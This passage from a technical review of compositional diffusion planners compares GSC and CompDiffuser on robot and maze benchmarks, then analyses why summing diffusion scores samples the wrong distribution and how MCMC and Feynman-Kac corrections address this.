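In the left version, the first skill follows its own data and the second must start wherever the first ends. In the right version, the second skill follows its own data and the first must lead up to it. GSC mixes the two by scoring the shared state as $\gamma$ times the first model's score plus $1-\gamma$ times the second's. Mishra and colleagues found that with $\gamma = 1$ the robot placed the box without regard to the later push, and with $\gamma = 0$ the plan contained states inconsistent with the starting scene. They chose $\gamma = 0.5$, which is overlap averaging. In *Generative Factor Chaining*, Mishra, Chen and Xu (2024) write this choice as dividing by the square root of $q_1(s_1)\,q_2(s_1)$.

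A toy experiment shows how a later skill can change an earlier action. Mishra and colleagues trained one model on steps from a square region to either of two circles, and another on steps that began only in the lower circle. When they sampled both models together, the paths went through the lower circle. A planner that chose the first step without considering the second could have ended in the upper circle and been unable to continue.

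They then tested GSC on nine simulated tasks, none of which appeared as a whole sequence in the training data. They mainly compared it with STAP, an earlier method that learns each skill by reinforcement learning and then searches for the actions most likely to make the whole sequence succeed. The table gives success rates in per cent over 100 attempts.

| Task | Skills in sequence | STAP | GSC | GSC with spacing constraint |
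|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach with hook 1 | 4 | 88 | 84 | – |
| Reach with hook 2 | 5 | 82 | 84 | – |
| Reach with hook 3 | 5 | 76 | 76 | – |
| Push under rack 1 | 4 | 40 | 68 | – |
| Push under rack 2 | 6 | 52 | 60 | – |
| Push under rack 3 | 8 | 18 | 18 | – |
| Pack the rack 1 | 6 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Pack the rack 2 | 6 | 68 | 80 | 100 |
| Pack the rack 3 | 8 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

The two methods were about equal on the hook tasks, where differences of four points or less are within sampling error. GSC did clearly better on the shortest pushing task and on packing four boxes, but neither method reliably completed the eight-skill push. GSC's success rates also depend partly on a network outside the skill chain, trained on failures as well as successes. GSC generates several candidate plans and keeps the one this network rates most likely to work.

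The last column shows the effect of adding a guidance term to a chain. In the packing tasks, placing the first box in the middle of the rack can leave no room for the fourth. Mishra and colleagues added a term that favours large distances between all the places where the robot puts boxes. At each noise level, the program estimates the clean plan, measures how well it meets the constraint, and adds the gradient of that measure with respect to the noisy plan. Success on the hardest packing task rose from 50% to 100%, although no skill model had been trained to space boxes out. This was a favourable case for a constraint, because spreading the boxes out also helps them fit.

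GSC can only chain skills in a single sequence. If a robot takes two objects out of a box, how it grasps the first should not affect the second, but in GSC each skill passes its influence along the chain. Mishra and colleagues replaced this sequence with a graph of objects and robot arms, so two arms can act at the same time and only skills that involve the same object affect each other directly.

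### CompDiffuser

CompDiffuser, the planner that Luo and colleagues developed, does not need an order of skills. It uses one model of short trajectories for every segment, and it learns how neighbouring segments should fit together instead of averaging them. Luo and colleagues write the distribution of a plan with $K$ segments $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$, start $q_s$ and goal $q_g$ as

$$p(\tau \mid q_s,q_g) \propto p(\tau_1 \mid q_s,\tau_2)\;p(\tau_K \mid \tau_{K-1},q_g)\prod_{k=2}^{K-1} p(\tau_k \mid \tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1}).$$

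This formula differs from the Bethe formula. For two segments $A$ and $B$, the product $p(A \mid B)\,p(B \mid A)$ equals $p(A,B)^2/\big(p(A)\,p(B)\big)$, which differs from $p(A,B)$ unless the segments are independent. The formula is best read as a list of what each segment depends on. Gibbs sampling is an established way to sample from such conditional distributions. It repeatedly regenerates each segment given the current versions of its neighbours. Luo and colleagues considered this too slow and combined the updates with denoising.

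Their denoiser takes a noisy segment as input, along with the noisy states where it overlaps its neighbours. Training requires only short recordings. The program makes two copies of a recorded trajectory, usually 160 timesteps long, with different random noise at the same noise level. The denoiser has to recover the clean trajectory from the first copy, using the opening and closing stretches of the second in place of the overlaps with neighbouring segments that it will receive during planning. The program sometimes replaces the opening stretch with the true starting state, or the closing stretch with the true final state, so the same network can also generate segments that begin at the robot's position or end at the goal.

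To make a plan, the program fills all $K$ segments with noise and denoises them together. Luo and colleagues tried two schedules. Parallel sampling updates all the segments at once, using each segment's neighbours from the previous noise level, so a change in one segment reaches only the adjacent segments at each step. Sequential sampling updates the segments from first to last within each noise level, so each one uses a left neighbour that is already slightly cleaner. A change near the start can then travel down the whole chain in one pass, while information from the goal still moves back one segment per noise level. Running the passes from goal to start worked about as well, with 56% success in the giant point maze against 55% for start to goal.

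Sequential sampling took 5.0 seconds to generate a plan of nine segments on one graphics processor, compared with 2.7 seconds for parallel sampling and 0.23 seconds for a single model that generated a plan of the same length in one piece. However, sequential sampling raised the success rate in the giant ant maze from 48% to 65%, so Luo and colleagues used it for their main results.

After denoising, neighbouring segments still differ slightly where they overlap. The program generates a batch of plans, keeps the one with the smallest average difference, and blends each overlap with weights that shift gradually from one segment to the next.

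When the program replans after the agent has strayed, it uses fewer segments the closer the agent is to the goal, because an overlong plan wanders back and forth to fill the extra timesteps. Replanning made little difference in the medium mazes, but in the giant mazes it raised the success rate from 53% to 68% for the point agent and from 27% to 65% for the ant.

### Results on the OGBench mazes

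Luo and colleagues tested CompDiffuser on the OGBench stitch datasets against six offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from fixed recordings without practising in the maze. The strongest of the six were QRL, which learns a measure of distance between states, and HIQL, which chooses a nearby subgoal and then an action to reach it. Luo and colleagues also ran GSC's overlap averaging with CompDiffuser's own trained network, so that in this comparison the two methods differ only in how they join segments. The table shows average success rates in per cent over five training runs.

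| Agent and maze | Best offline reinforcement learning | Overlap averaging | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 80 (QRL) | 100 | 100 |
| Point, large | 84 (QRL) | 100 | 100 |
| Point, giant | 50 (QRL) | 29 | 68 |
| Ant, medium | 94 (HIQL) | 97 | 96 |
| Ant, large | 67 (HIQL) | 66 | 86 |
| Ant, giant | 21 (HIQL) | 20 | 65 |
| Humanoid, medium | 96 (HIQL) | 92 | 91 |
| Humanoid, large | 31 (HIQL) | 70 | 72 |
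| Humanoid, giant | 12 (HIQL) | 5 | 67 |

In the medium mazes, all three approaches work well for the ant and the humanoid. Their differences grow with maze size, as we would expect if joining pieces is the hard part. CompDiffuser reaches about two thirds of the goals in every giant maze, while overlap averaging reaches at most 29%.

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of segments in the giant point maze, without replanning. CompDiffuser's success rate stayed between 50% and 56% for seven to twelve segments. Overlap averaging succeeded 21% of the time with seven segments, 2% with ten and 0% with eleven or twelve. Mode-averaging is a likely cause, since each extra joint is another place where two segments can follow different routes.

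The time limits in the comparison with reinforcement learning were reasonably fair. Park and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had measured a 2% success rate for HIQL in the giant ant maze. Luo and colleagues allowed longer attempts in some mazes and reran the baselines under the same limits, which raised HIQL's score in the giant ant maze to 21%.

CompDiffuser had another advantage because it planned only the agent's position on the floor. When Luo and colleagues added the ant's joint positions to the plan, success in the giant maze fell from 65% to 41%. Adding joint velocities as well lowered it to 28%, not far above HIQL. In the large maze, both fuller plans scored 66%, against 67% for HIQL. Much of the lead therefore depends on a designer knowing that position is what matters in a maze. Choosing what to include in the plan is harder for a robot that has to grip a box correctly.

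The case for chaining is stronger when the alternative is a single long model. In an older set of three point mazes, each recording stays inside one region, and neighbouring regions overlap by a single block. Decision Diffuser, trained on these recordings to generate whole plans, succeeded in 0%, 30% and 0% of attempts in the three mazes. CompDiffuser succeeded every time, and overlap averaging succeeded in 100%, 93% and 99% of attempts. For short chains, even simple averaging can solve tasks on which a single model usually fails.

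In AntSoccer, an ant has to walk to a ball before dribbling it, but CompDiffuser isn't given that order. It has to generate segments that connect a start state, where the ant is far from the ball, to a goal that places the ball somewhere else. CompDiffuser outperformed all the baselines in both the open arena and the medium maze. The maze remains difficult, though, and the 2026 planner by Mishra and colleagues, which adds a search to overlap averaging, succeeded there only 18% of the time.

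### What the user has to supply

Both planners need more than short recordings.

| Requirement | GSC | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Order of skills | Yes, with the objects each skill acts on | No |
| Number of segments | Set by the order of skills | Chosen by hand for each maze |
| Goal | A condition on the final state | A target state |
| Low-level controller | Ready-made routines for the four skills | A network trained on the same recordings |

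Much of GSC's success comes from being given the order of skills. In the 2026 paper by Mishra and colleagues, a version of GSC given the correct order succeeded in 78% and 80% of attempts on two hook tasks and in 88% and 64% on two pushing tasks. Overlap averaging without the order succeeded in 18%, 4%, 0% and 0%. It also used one model for all skills instead of one per skill, so the order may not explain the whole difference. Still, choosing both the skills and the actions is a much harder problem than choosing only the actions.

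CompDiffuser avoids this requirement, but someone has to choose how many segments the plan will have. In the main tests, Luo and colleagues used three segments for the medium ant maze, six for the large one and nine for the giant one. A few too many segments do little harm, as the test with seven to twelve showed. With too few, the plan still starts at the agent and ends at the goal, but there are gaps between segments. On one route across the giant maze that needs at least eight segments, plans with three to six had gaps in the middle.

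A feasible plan can also fail because of the low-level controller. CompDiffuser's controller takes the current state and a planned state a few steps ahead, and outputs an action. Success in the giant ant maze stayed between 60% and 68% when the controller looked anywhere from 8 to 28 steps ahead. But in one failure that Luo and colleagues describe, the ant got stuck on a right turn while following a feasible plan that reached the goal.

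## The objection that adding scores samples the wrong distribution

Adding guidance terms and chaining segments both rely on formulas that hold for finished plans, but a planner has to apply them to noisy ones. Du and colleagues argued in 2023 that the summed scores are generally wrong for noisy plans, and that a different sampling procedure can correct the problem without retraining any model.

### Why the order of noising and multiplying matters

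Let $q_1$ be the density of finished plans that end at the door and $q_2$ the density of finished plans that stay dry. Let $N_i(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)$ be the density with which the noising rule turns a finished plan $\tau^0$ into the noisy plan $\tau^i$. To sample from the product of $q_1$ and $q_2$ by ordinary denoising, the planner needs the score of the noised product:

$$\nabla \log \int q_1(\tau^0)\,q_2(\tau^0)\,N_i(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)\,d\tau^0 .$$

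Adding the scores of two trained models gives something else, the score of the product of two noised densities:

$$\nabla \log \int q_1(\tau^0)\,N_i(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)\,d\tau^0 \;+\; \nabla \log \int q_2(\tau^0)\,N_i(\tau^i \mid \tau^0)\,d\tau^0 .$$

The integral of a product is generally not the product of the integrals. In the first formula, a single finished plan has to be plausible under both experts and be a possible origin of $\tau^i$. In the second, each integral can use a different finished plan. Suppose a very noisy plan could have come from a wet route to the door or from a dry route to the window. Both integrals are then large, even if no dry route to the door could plausibly have produced that noisy plan. At zero noise, a plan's only possible origin is itself, so the two formulas agree.

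The corridor example shows that noising the product of two Gaussians gives a different distribution from multiplying the noised Gaussians. The two Gaussians are centred on 2 and 6 metres, each with a variance of 1, so their product has a variance of 0.5. At the noise level where $\sigma_i^2 = 0.5$, noising the product gives a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75$. If we noise the two Gaussians first, each keeps its variance of 1, and their product has a variance of 0.5.

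### A Gaussian example

In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) calculated how far off the final samples are when every distribution is a Gaussian centred on zero. Suppose the prior has a variance of 1 and each of two conditions reduces it to 0.5. The rule from Decision Diffuser, with a guidance scale of 1, multiplies the two conditional densities and divides by the prior. Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), and dividing subtracts them. The correct combination therefore has a precision of $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$ and a variance of 1/3.

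Soiffer and colleagues then consider a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh randomness while denoising. Given the summed scores, it multiplies the conditional variances and divides by the prior's, returning a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 / 1 = 0.25$. This happens because each small denoising step rescales the sample by a factor whose logarithm is linear in the score. These logarithms add up over the run, so the total rescaling is the product of the conditional models' rescalings divided by the prior's. Each conditional model alone would scale the starting noise by $\sqrt{0.5}$ and the prior would leave it unchanged, so together they scale it by 0.5.

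If the two conditions have precisions of $1+a$ and $1+b$, the correct combined precision is $1+a+b$, but the sampler produces $(1+a)(1+b)$. The error is $ab$, which is zero when one of the conditions has no effect on the quantity. In many dimensions, the error is also zero if the prior splits into independent blocks and each condition changes a different block. Soiffer and colleagues call such distributions factorized conditionals, and for them the summed scores are exact at every noise level. Conditions on the robot's route and on how hard it grips the box might come close to this, but "ends at the door" and "stays dry" do not, since both concern the route.

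Samplers that add fresh noise at each step, as Diffuser does, also sample the wrong distribution, but the error is smaller. With the noise included, the same calculation gives a variance of 7/24, or about 0.29. The error also affects guidance with a single condition whenever the scale is not 1. In the earlier corridor example with $\lambda = 1.8$, the formula gave a standard deviation of 0.79 metres, but the deterministic sampler would return 0.57.

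Now suppose each condition widens the distribution to a variance of 3. The precision of the combination is $1/3 + 1/3 - 1 = -1/3$, so the density grows with distance from zero, like $\exp(x^2/6)$. Its integral is infinite, which leaves no valid distribution to sample from. The deterministic sampler still returns a Gaussian, with a variance of $3 \times 3 / 1 = 9$, and the user could not detect the problem from its output.

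This can't happen when the conditions are true properties of the prior's own plans, because the probability that a plan has a property is at most 1, and multiplying by it never raises the density. It can happen when the components come from separate data, for instance if the prior describes one cautious robot and the two conditional models describe robots that roam more widely.

### Why Du and colleagues blame the sampler

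At each noise level, the sum of the experts' scores is the correct score of the product of the noised experts. At zero noise, this product is exactly the distribution the user wants. At full noise, with two experts, it is a Gaussian with a variance of 1/2. The denoising procedure assumes that the distribution at each noise level is a noised copy of the one at the level below, and these products don't satisfy that assumption. The samples would therefore be wrong even if the trained networks were perfect.

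Du and colleagues tested this on points in a plane. One expert was a ring of eight Gaussian clusters and the other a narrow vertical strip, so their product lies mostly where the strip crosses the ring. They measured the samples' average log-likelihood under the true product, where higher is better. Ordinary denoising gave −6.47. With the same networks, a sampler designed for the sequence of products gave between 1.79 and 2.40. Because that sampler takes more computation, they also trained a model with enough extra noise levels for ordinary denoising to take as much, but this reached only −2.92.

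Their experiment with images is less clear. They trained a model on pictures of one to five cubes, each labelled with the position of one cube, and then combined up to five positions using Decision Diffuser's formula. The table shows the percentage of images in which every cube was in the right place. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is one of their improved samplers, and the last two columns use a network that outputs an energy, which allows a further correction.

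| Positions requested | Ordinary denoising | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Energy network, ordinary denoising | Energy network, corrected Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 91.6 |
| 3 | 66.3 | 73.6 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 51.0 | 72.7 |

The better samplers win in every row, including the first, which has only one position. With one position the prior terms cancel, leaving the conditional model's score, so adding scores introduces no error. Yet the gain is about as large with one position as with five (8 points against 5 without the energy network, and 21 against 22 with it). Much of the improvement must therefore come from the extra sampling steps correcting the network's ordinary mistakes, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much harm the summing does.

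### Annealed MCMC

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, is a family of methods that draw samples by making many small random moves. If the moves leave the target distribution unchanged, a long enough chain ends up distributed according to the target, wherever it began. The simplest method that uses a score is the Langevin step,

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\, s(\tau) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi ,$$

where $s$ is the score, $\eta$ is a small step size and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The score pulls the plan towards likely regions and the noise keeps the samples spread out.

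Annealed MCMC starts from pure noise and takes several Langevin steps with the summed score for the highest noise level. It then continues from the resulting plan with the summed score for the next level down, and repeats this until it reaches zero noise. The intermediate distributions only have to change gradually and end at the product distribution. They don't have to be noised copies of the product, because the chain readjusts to each one.

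Most diffusion programs need only a small change to do this. Suppose the program adds a little noise of variance $\beta$ to a plan and then takes one denoising step back to the same level. The denoising step moves the plan by $\beta$ times the score and adds more noise of variance $\beta$. For small $\beta$, the net effect is to add $\beta s(\tau)$ and noise of variance $2\beta$, which is a Langevin step with $\eta = \beta$. Repeated noising and denoising at one level, which is common in planners that chain segments, is therefore a simple form of MCMC. Du and colleagues describe a variant that repeats only the denoising step. It adds half as much noise as a Langevin step, so its samples are more concentrated than the target. For a Gaussian, their variance is half the correct value.

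Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the plan a random momentum and follows the resulting motion over the energy surface for several steps before drawing a new momentum. It explores faster than Langevin sampling and did better in both experiments above.

Du and colleagues report that their samplers can take five times as long as ordinary denoising. They also had to turn off a default in diffusion software that clips intermediate values to a fixed range, because clipping made their chains drift towards images of uniform texture. Their method failed to produce a sensible product of two experts whose distributions did not overlap, and more sampling does not fix this. A robot that has to bound and pace at the same moment faces the same problem.

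The problem also arises outside image generation and planning. In *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC*, Trojan, Fearnhead and Nemeth (2024) split a large dataset into parts, train a diffusion model on posterior samples from each part, and multiply the modelled distributions. They note that summing the scores gives the wrong mean as well as the wrong variance, even for Gaussians, and they use annealed MCMC instead. They also shift and rescale each model first, so that the chain starts from a Gaussian approximation of the product, which is closer to the target than standard noise.

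### Metropolis correction

Langevin sampling is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps. When the correct distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1/3, steps of $\eta = 0.1$ give a variance of 0.39. Smaller steps reduce the error, but the sampler needs more of them to converge.

The Metropolis correction removes the error at any step size. The program treats each move as a proposal and accepts it with probability

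$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\tau')\,k(\tau \mid \tau')}{p(\tau)\,k(\tau' \mid \tau)}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the current plan, $\tau'$ the proposed one, and $k(\tau' \mid \tau)$ the density of proposing $\tau'$ from $\tau$. Otherwise the plan stays where it is. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, but the program still needs to know how much more probable one plan is than the other, which is a difference in energy. An ordinary diffusion model outputs only the score.

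Du and colleagues avoid this problem by training a network that outputs a single number, the energy, and differentiating it to obtain the score. The corrected samplers gave their best results, including those in the last column of the table above. However, each score requires a second pass through the network, which doubles memory and computation, and existing diffusion models have to be retrained in this form.

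*MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate energy differences from an ordinary diffusion model, which outputs only the score. The difference in energy between two plans is the score added up along a path from one to the other, with the sign reversed, just as the difference in height between two points on a hillside is the slope added up along any path between them. The method evaluates the score at a few points on a straight line between the plans, or on the curve that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has just followed, and sums the contributions. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, where the true energy differences are known, the typical error was 7.1%, compared with 8.4% for a network trained to output the energy.

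They then repeated the ring-and-strip experiment. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of the samples (lower is better) and the running time on a desktop graphics processor.

| Sampler | Negative log-likelihood | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising | 8.15 | 0.11 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, no correction | 5.77 | 1.19 |
| Corrected, five points on a straight line | 4.07 | 9.56 |
| Corrected, along the path already followed | 4.07 | 1.48 |
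| Corrected, with an energy network | 4.09 | 21.02 |

Following the existing path takes little extra computation because the program has already computed the scores there. The correction then adds only about a quarter to the computation needed for uncorrected Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which itself needs about ten times as much as ordinary denoising.

On real images the gains were mixed. Sjöberg and colleagues steered a model of small photographs towards a requested class and measured the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The correction reduced this distance from 31.8 to 13.3, while uncorrected sampling reduced it only to 28.6. But accuracy, the share of images that a separate classifier assigned to the requested class, rose only from 74.2% to 75.8%, while uncorrected Langevin steps reached 82.9%. With a large pretrained model, accuracy did not improve (50.0%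 before and 49.9% after). Even at the best settings, the sampler accepted only about 5% of proposals, so most of the computation went to rejected ones. For a planner, satisfying the condition matters more than resembling the training data, so these results are less encouraging than the two-dimensional ones.

The path method requires the score to be the gradient of some energy; otherwise, the answer depends on which path the program takes. A single well-trained model comes close enough to meeting this condition, but Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, show that the usual way of stitching segments generally produces a score that is not a gradient. In the five-state plan from the previous section, the first segment's model alone supplies the score at $x_2$, while the planner averages two models at the shared state $x_3$. The score at $x_2$ therefore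 responds to a change in $x_3$ twice as strongly as the score at $x_3$ responds to a change in $x_2$. The two responses would be equal if the stitched score were the gradient of any function, so it has no corresponding energy. Langevin steps with that score would still converge, but to a distribution with no known formula, and a Metropolis correction would be impossible because there is no energy from which to compute the acceptance ratio. Instead of changing the sampler, Sun and colleagues define one energy for the whole plan, as a sum of local energies, and use its gradient as the score.

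### Feynman-Kac correction

A third remedy keeps ordinary denoising with the summed scores and compensates for the error afterwards. In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) run a batch of samples, called particles, side by side and give each one a weight. The name comes from the Feynman-Kac formula, which relates weighted random paths to equations for how densities change.

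The weights account for exactly the term that summing leaves out. Adding noise spreads a density out at a rate that depends on its second derivative. In one dimension, the second derivative of a product is

$$(q_1 q_2)'' = q_1'' q_2 + q_1 q_2'' + 2\,q_1' q_2' .$$

Spreading out the two experts separately accounts for the first two terms but not the third. Divided by the density $q_1 q_2$, the third term is twice the product of the two scores. At a denoising step with variance $\Sigma_i$, the program therefore adds

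$$\Sigma_i\; s_1(\tau)\cdot s_2(\tau)$$

to the logarithm of each particle's weight. Particles gain weight where the two scores point the same way and lose it where they oppose each other.

In the corridor, denoising with the summed scores and fresh noise gives stopping places with the correct mean of 4 metres but a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Near the end of denoising, the product of the scores is $(x-2)(x-6)$, which is −4 for a particle at 4 metres and −3 for one at 3 or 5 metres. Particles in the middle therefore lose weight fastest, which widens the distribution towards the correct variance.

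At intervals the program resamples the particles, copying those with large weights and deleting those with small ones. This keeps the batch the same size and directs computation to promising candidates. The procedure is called sequential Monte Carlo. The weights use scores that the program has already computed, so the amount of computation depends almost entirely on the number of particles.

For classifier-free guidance with one condition and scale $\lambda$, the amount added is $\tfrac12\lambda(\lambda-1)\,\Sigma_i$ times the squared length of the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. This amount is zero at $\lambda = 1$, where plain guidance is already exact.

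When the scores are exact, the method works as the theory predicts. Soiffer and colleagues measured the distance between generated samples and the true combination for several sets of two-dimensional Gaussians. In the hardest set, the distance was 0.64 with a single particle, which is the same as plain summing, and 0.08 with 256 particles. With factorized conditionals, the weights never change, so the corrected and plain samplers are identical. When a network has learned the scores imperfectly, the correction can make the samples worse because the weights amplify the network's errors.

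Skreta and colleagues also tried the correction on a large image generator, with prompts that asked for two objects in two different colours. On an automatic check of whether the image matched the prompt, standard guidance scored 0.16 and the corrected version scored 0.27. But they tested only eight prompts and used 64 particles per image. Nearly all the particles in a batch became copies of one another, because a few large weights dominate when the samples have many dimensions. Dividing the weights by a constant and resampling during only part of the run produced more variety and a similar score of 0.28.

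In a second test, they designed molecules to bind to two proteins at once. In its best setting, the correction raised the product of the two predicted binding scores from 68.1 to 75.5, but a measure of variety among the molecules fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The correction brought no improvement in the setting that matches earlier work on the same task.

### Distilled energies and arbitrary combinations

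Weights can also come from energies. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (Thornton, Béthune and colleagues, 2025) distills an existing diffusion model into an energy network by training the network to reproduce the model's scores. Distillation is more stable than training the energy on data because the existing model's prediction is a less noisy target than a single training example. On a standard set of small images, the distance between generated and real images was 3.01 for the distilled network, 6.17 for an energy network trained directly on data, and 2.21 for the original model. The distilled network's images are therefore slightly worse than the original model's, but it provides an explicit energy.

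To sample from a product, Thornton and colleagues propose moves with the summed scores and weight each particle by the product of the two densities divided by the proposal density. On the two-dimensional test, this recovered the product where ordinary denoising failed. On faces, combining a model of men with a model of people wearing glasses produced men with glasses, but with visible repeats in a batch of 64. They point out that MCMC does not lose variety in this way, but its steps must run one after another, while particles can run in parallel. They suggest taking some MCMC steps after each resampling to move the copies apart.

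*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) extends the method to almost any formula that combines the densities of several models. One example is $p_1/(1 + 100\,p_2)$, which is large where the first model gives high density and the second gives low density. This is much closer to "the first but not the second" than the subtraction in Decision Diffuser. The extended method can also represent "or" as a mixture of densities, which summing scores can't do. A reward adds one more term to the weights.

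Using such formulas requires tracking each particle's density under every model as the particle moves. This requires the divergence of each model's motion, which is a sum of one derivative per dimension. At every step, the exact calculation would take 784 backward passes through each network for a 784-pixel image, and 700 for the robot's plan of 700 numbers. Mattar and Freedman instead estimated the divergence from ten random directions. They also needed high-precision arithmetic and a cap on the densities to prevent overflow. On Gaussians with known scores, using 100,000 particles per model, the samples closely matched the exact answer. Their only test with trained networks used handwritten digits, and they judged it by inspecting the images and weights because no exact answer was available.

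### Use in planners

Few planners use any of these corrections except the simplest, which is to take extra steps at each noise level. These steps helped Diffusion-CCSP, but its modules were trained together, so we cannot infer from its results how much the steps would help with separately trained terms.

*BayesFP* (2026) applies Feynman-Kac correction to flow-based robot policies, which are closely related to diffusion planners and learn a velocity that carries random noise to a finished trajectory. It uses the correction to combine several pretrained policies, or to favour trajectories with high reward, without further training. The paper describes the slowdown as negligible if the particles run in parallel and resampling is efficient.

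*Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* keeps the averaged scores, although they only approximate the distribution of whole plans. It adds a guidance term that steers each segment towards its own high-density regions.

The error can be acceptable in planning because a robot needs only one good plan, so samples that are too tightly clustered around good plans do little harm. Many planners also generate a batch of candidates and check them for collisions or gaps, which removes some of the bad samples the error produces. The same batch could serve as the particles for a Feynman-Kac correction with little extra computation, but resampling would replace some of the distinct candidates with copies, leaving fewer to choose from. Checking also can't help if the summed scores lead every candidate to the wrong side of the wet floor, which is most likely when the two conditions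 are seldom met together in the recordings.

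## The objection that the learned scores fail where the combined goal lies

Annealed MCMC and Feynman-Kac correction bring a planner's samples closer to the distribution that its networks define. If the networks' scores are wrong in the region where the combined plans lie, that distribution is wrong too. Soiffer and colleagues argue that the scores are often wrong there. They conjecture that when this happens, no technique applied during sampling can efficiently recover the right samples from an ordinary conditional diffusion model. They support the conjecture with theoretical arguments and experiments but do not prove it.

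### Sampling error and score estimation error

Let $q$ be the correct combination, $q_\theta$ the result of applying the same formula to the densities the networks have learned, and $\tilde q$ the distribution the sampler actually produces. For any distance $d$ between distributions, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(\tilde q, q) \;\le\; d(\tilde q, q_\theta) + d(q_\theta, q).$$

The first term on the right is the sampling error, which the previous section's remedies reduce. The second is the score estimation error, which a better sampler does not change. Because the inequality only sets an upper limit and the two errors can partly cancel, reducing the sampling error can make the final samples worse.

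Score estimation error arises because training minimises the average squared error over noisy copies of the recordings. Places that the recordings seldom reach hardly affect the average, so the network can be badly wrong there. This does little harm to a single model, because its samples stay near its data, but the samples from a combination can fall elsewhere. Soiffer and colleagues call a combination out-of-distribution when its typical samples lie where all the source distributions have low density. In the corridor example, only about 2% of the recordings stop beyond 4 metres, where the combination is centred.

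### Experiments with Gaussians

To separate the two errors, Soiffer and colleagues trained a small network to generate points in a plane from a prior and two conditional distributions, all Gaussians centred on zero. The first conditional distribution has a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the second has the reverse. The target is the product of the two conditional densities divided by the prior density.

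Changing only the prior moves the target in or out of the training data. With a prior variance of 10, the target has a variance of 1 and lies well inside the data. With a prior variance of 1, the target has a variance of 10 in both directions, and about 12% of its points are more than 3 units from the centre both horizontally and vertically, compared with about 0.1% of the points from either condition. In both cases, each condition changes only its own coordinate, so summing the scores causes no sampling error. With a prior variance of 20 or 1.1, each condition changes both coordinates.

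The table shows the distance between the samples and the target after training on 10,000 points, averaged over 30 training runs. Lower is better. The single-particle results use plain summing, and the 256-particle results use Feynman-Kac correction. The "exact" columns use the true scores instead of the network's.

| Prior variance | Target variance | Conditions separate | Learned, 1 particle | Learned, 256 particles | Exact, 1 particle | Exact, 256 particles |
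|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Yes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.95 | No | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 10 | Yes | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | No | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

With a prior variance of 1, plain summing gives a distance of 0.39 with learned scores and 0.11 with exact ones, and the gap comes from the network. The correction raises the learned-score distance to 2.82, barely better than the 3.16 from a sampler that puts every point at the centre. With only 1,000 training points, the corrected samples were worse than that, at 3.64.

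The correction does harm here because the particles' weights vary only through the network's errors, so resampling multiplies the particles that those errors happen to favour. This happened even though Soiffer and colleagues limited how much a weight could change in one step. Increasing the training data from 100 points to 10,000 reduced the error of plain summing from 0.97 to 0.39, but the correction still made the results worse.

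### Experiments with mixtures and room images

The results are less one-sided when each distribution is a mixture of several Gaussian clusters. In one test, the target's clusters lay where both conditions had plenty of data, and 256 particles cut the distance from 1.17 to 0.14. In another, the target lay where every source had low density. The distance fell from 3.96 with one particle to 2.17 with 16, then rose to 2.67 with 256.

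In the second test, a single particle with exact scores gave 4.21, no better than with learned scores, so most of the error there came from sampling. Soiffer and colleagues repeated their tests with a separate network for each distribution. In the second test, the separate networks reached 1.36 with 256 particles, slightly better than the 1.47 from exact scores. Score estimation error therefore doesn't always dominate when the target is out-of-distribution. But separate networks did worse in the Gaussian tests. With a prior variance of 1, their distance was 0.76 with one particle and 4.74 with 256. The results for separate networks matter for planners that combine models trained by different people.

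The most realistic test used pictures of rooms that Soiffer and colleagues made with a text-to-image model. Each room was empty or contained a couch, a second object, or both. The second object was either a framed painting on the wall or a coffee table, which competes with the couch for floor space. When the training data had many rooms with both objects, plain summing sometimes left one out, while using 16 particles produced both. When the data had few such rooms, using 16 particles mostly produced more warped images, and the couch and coffee table never appeared together. Soiffer and colleagues judged these samples by eye and reported no success rates.

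The second result is weaker evidence of bad scores than it looks. In the prior, 95% of rooms are empty, and rooms with only a couch, only the second object, or both make up 1.7% each. The couch condition is 95% rooms with only a couch, and the other condition is 95% rooms with only the second object. Multiplying the two conditions and dividing by the prior gives rooms with both objects a weight of $0.017 \times 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.017$, and each kind of single-object room a weight of $0.95 \times 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95$. After rescaling, fewer than 1% of the rooms should contain both objects, although Soiffer and colleagues say that the correct combination consists almost entirely of such rooms. Single-object rooms are therefore the correct result of the formula, and only the warping suggests bad scores.

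The Gaussian tests give the best support for the conjecture, but they cover only one correction method. Annealed MCMC would also converge to the learned combination instead of the correct one, but Soiffer and colleagues didn't test whether it amplifies errors in the same way.

### When adding scores is exact

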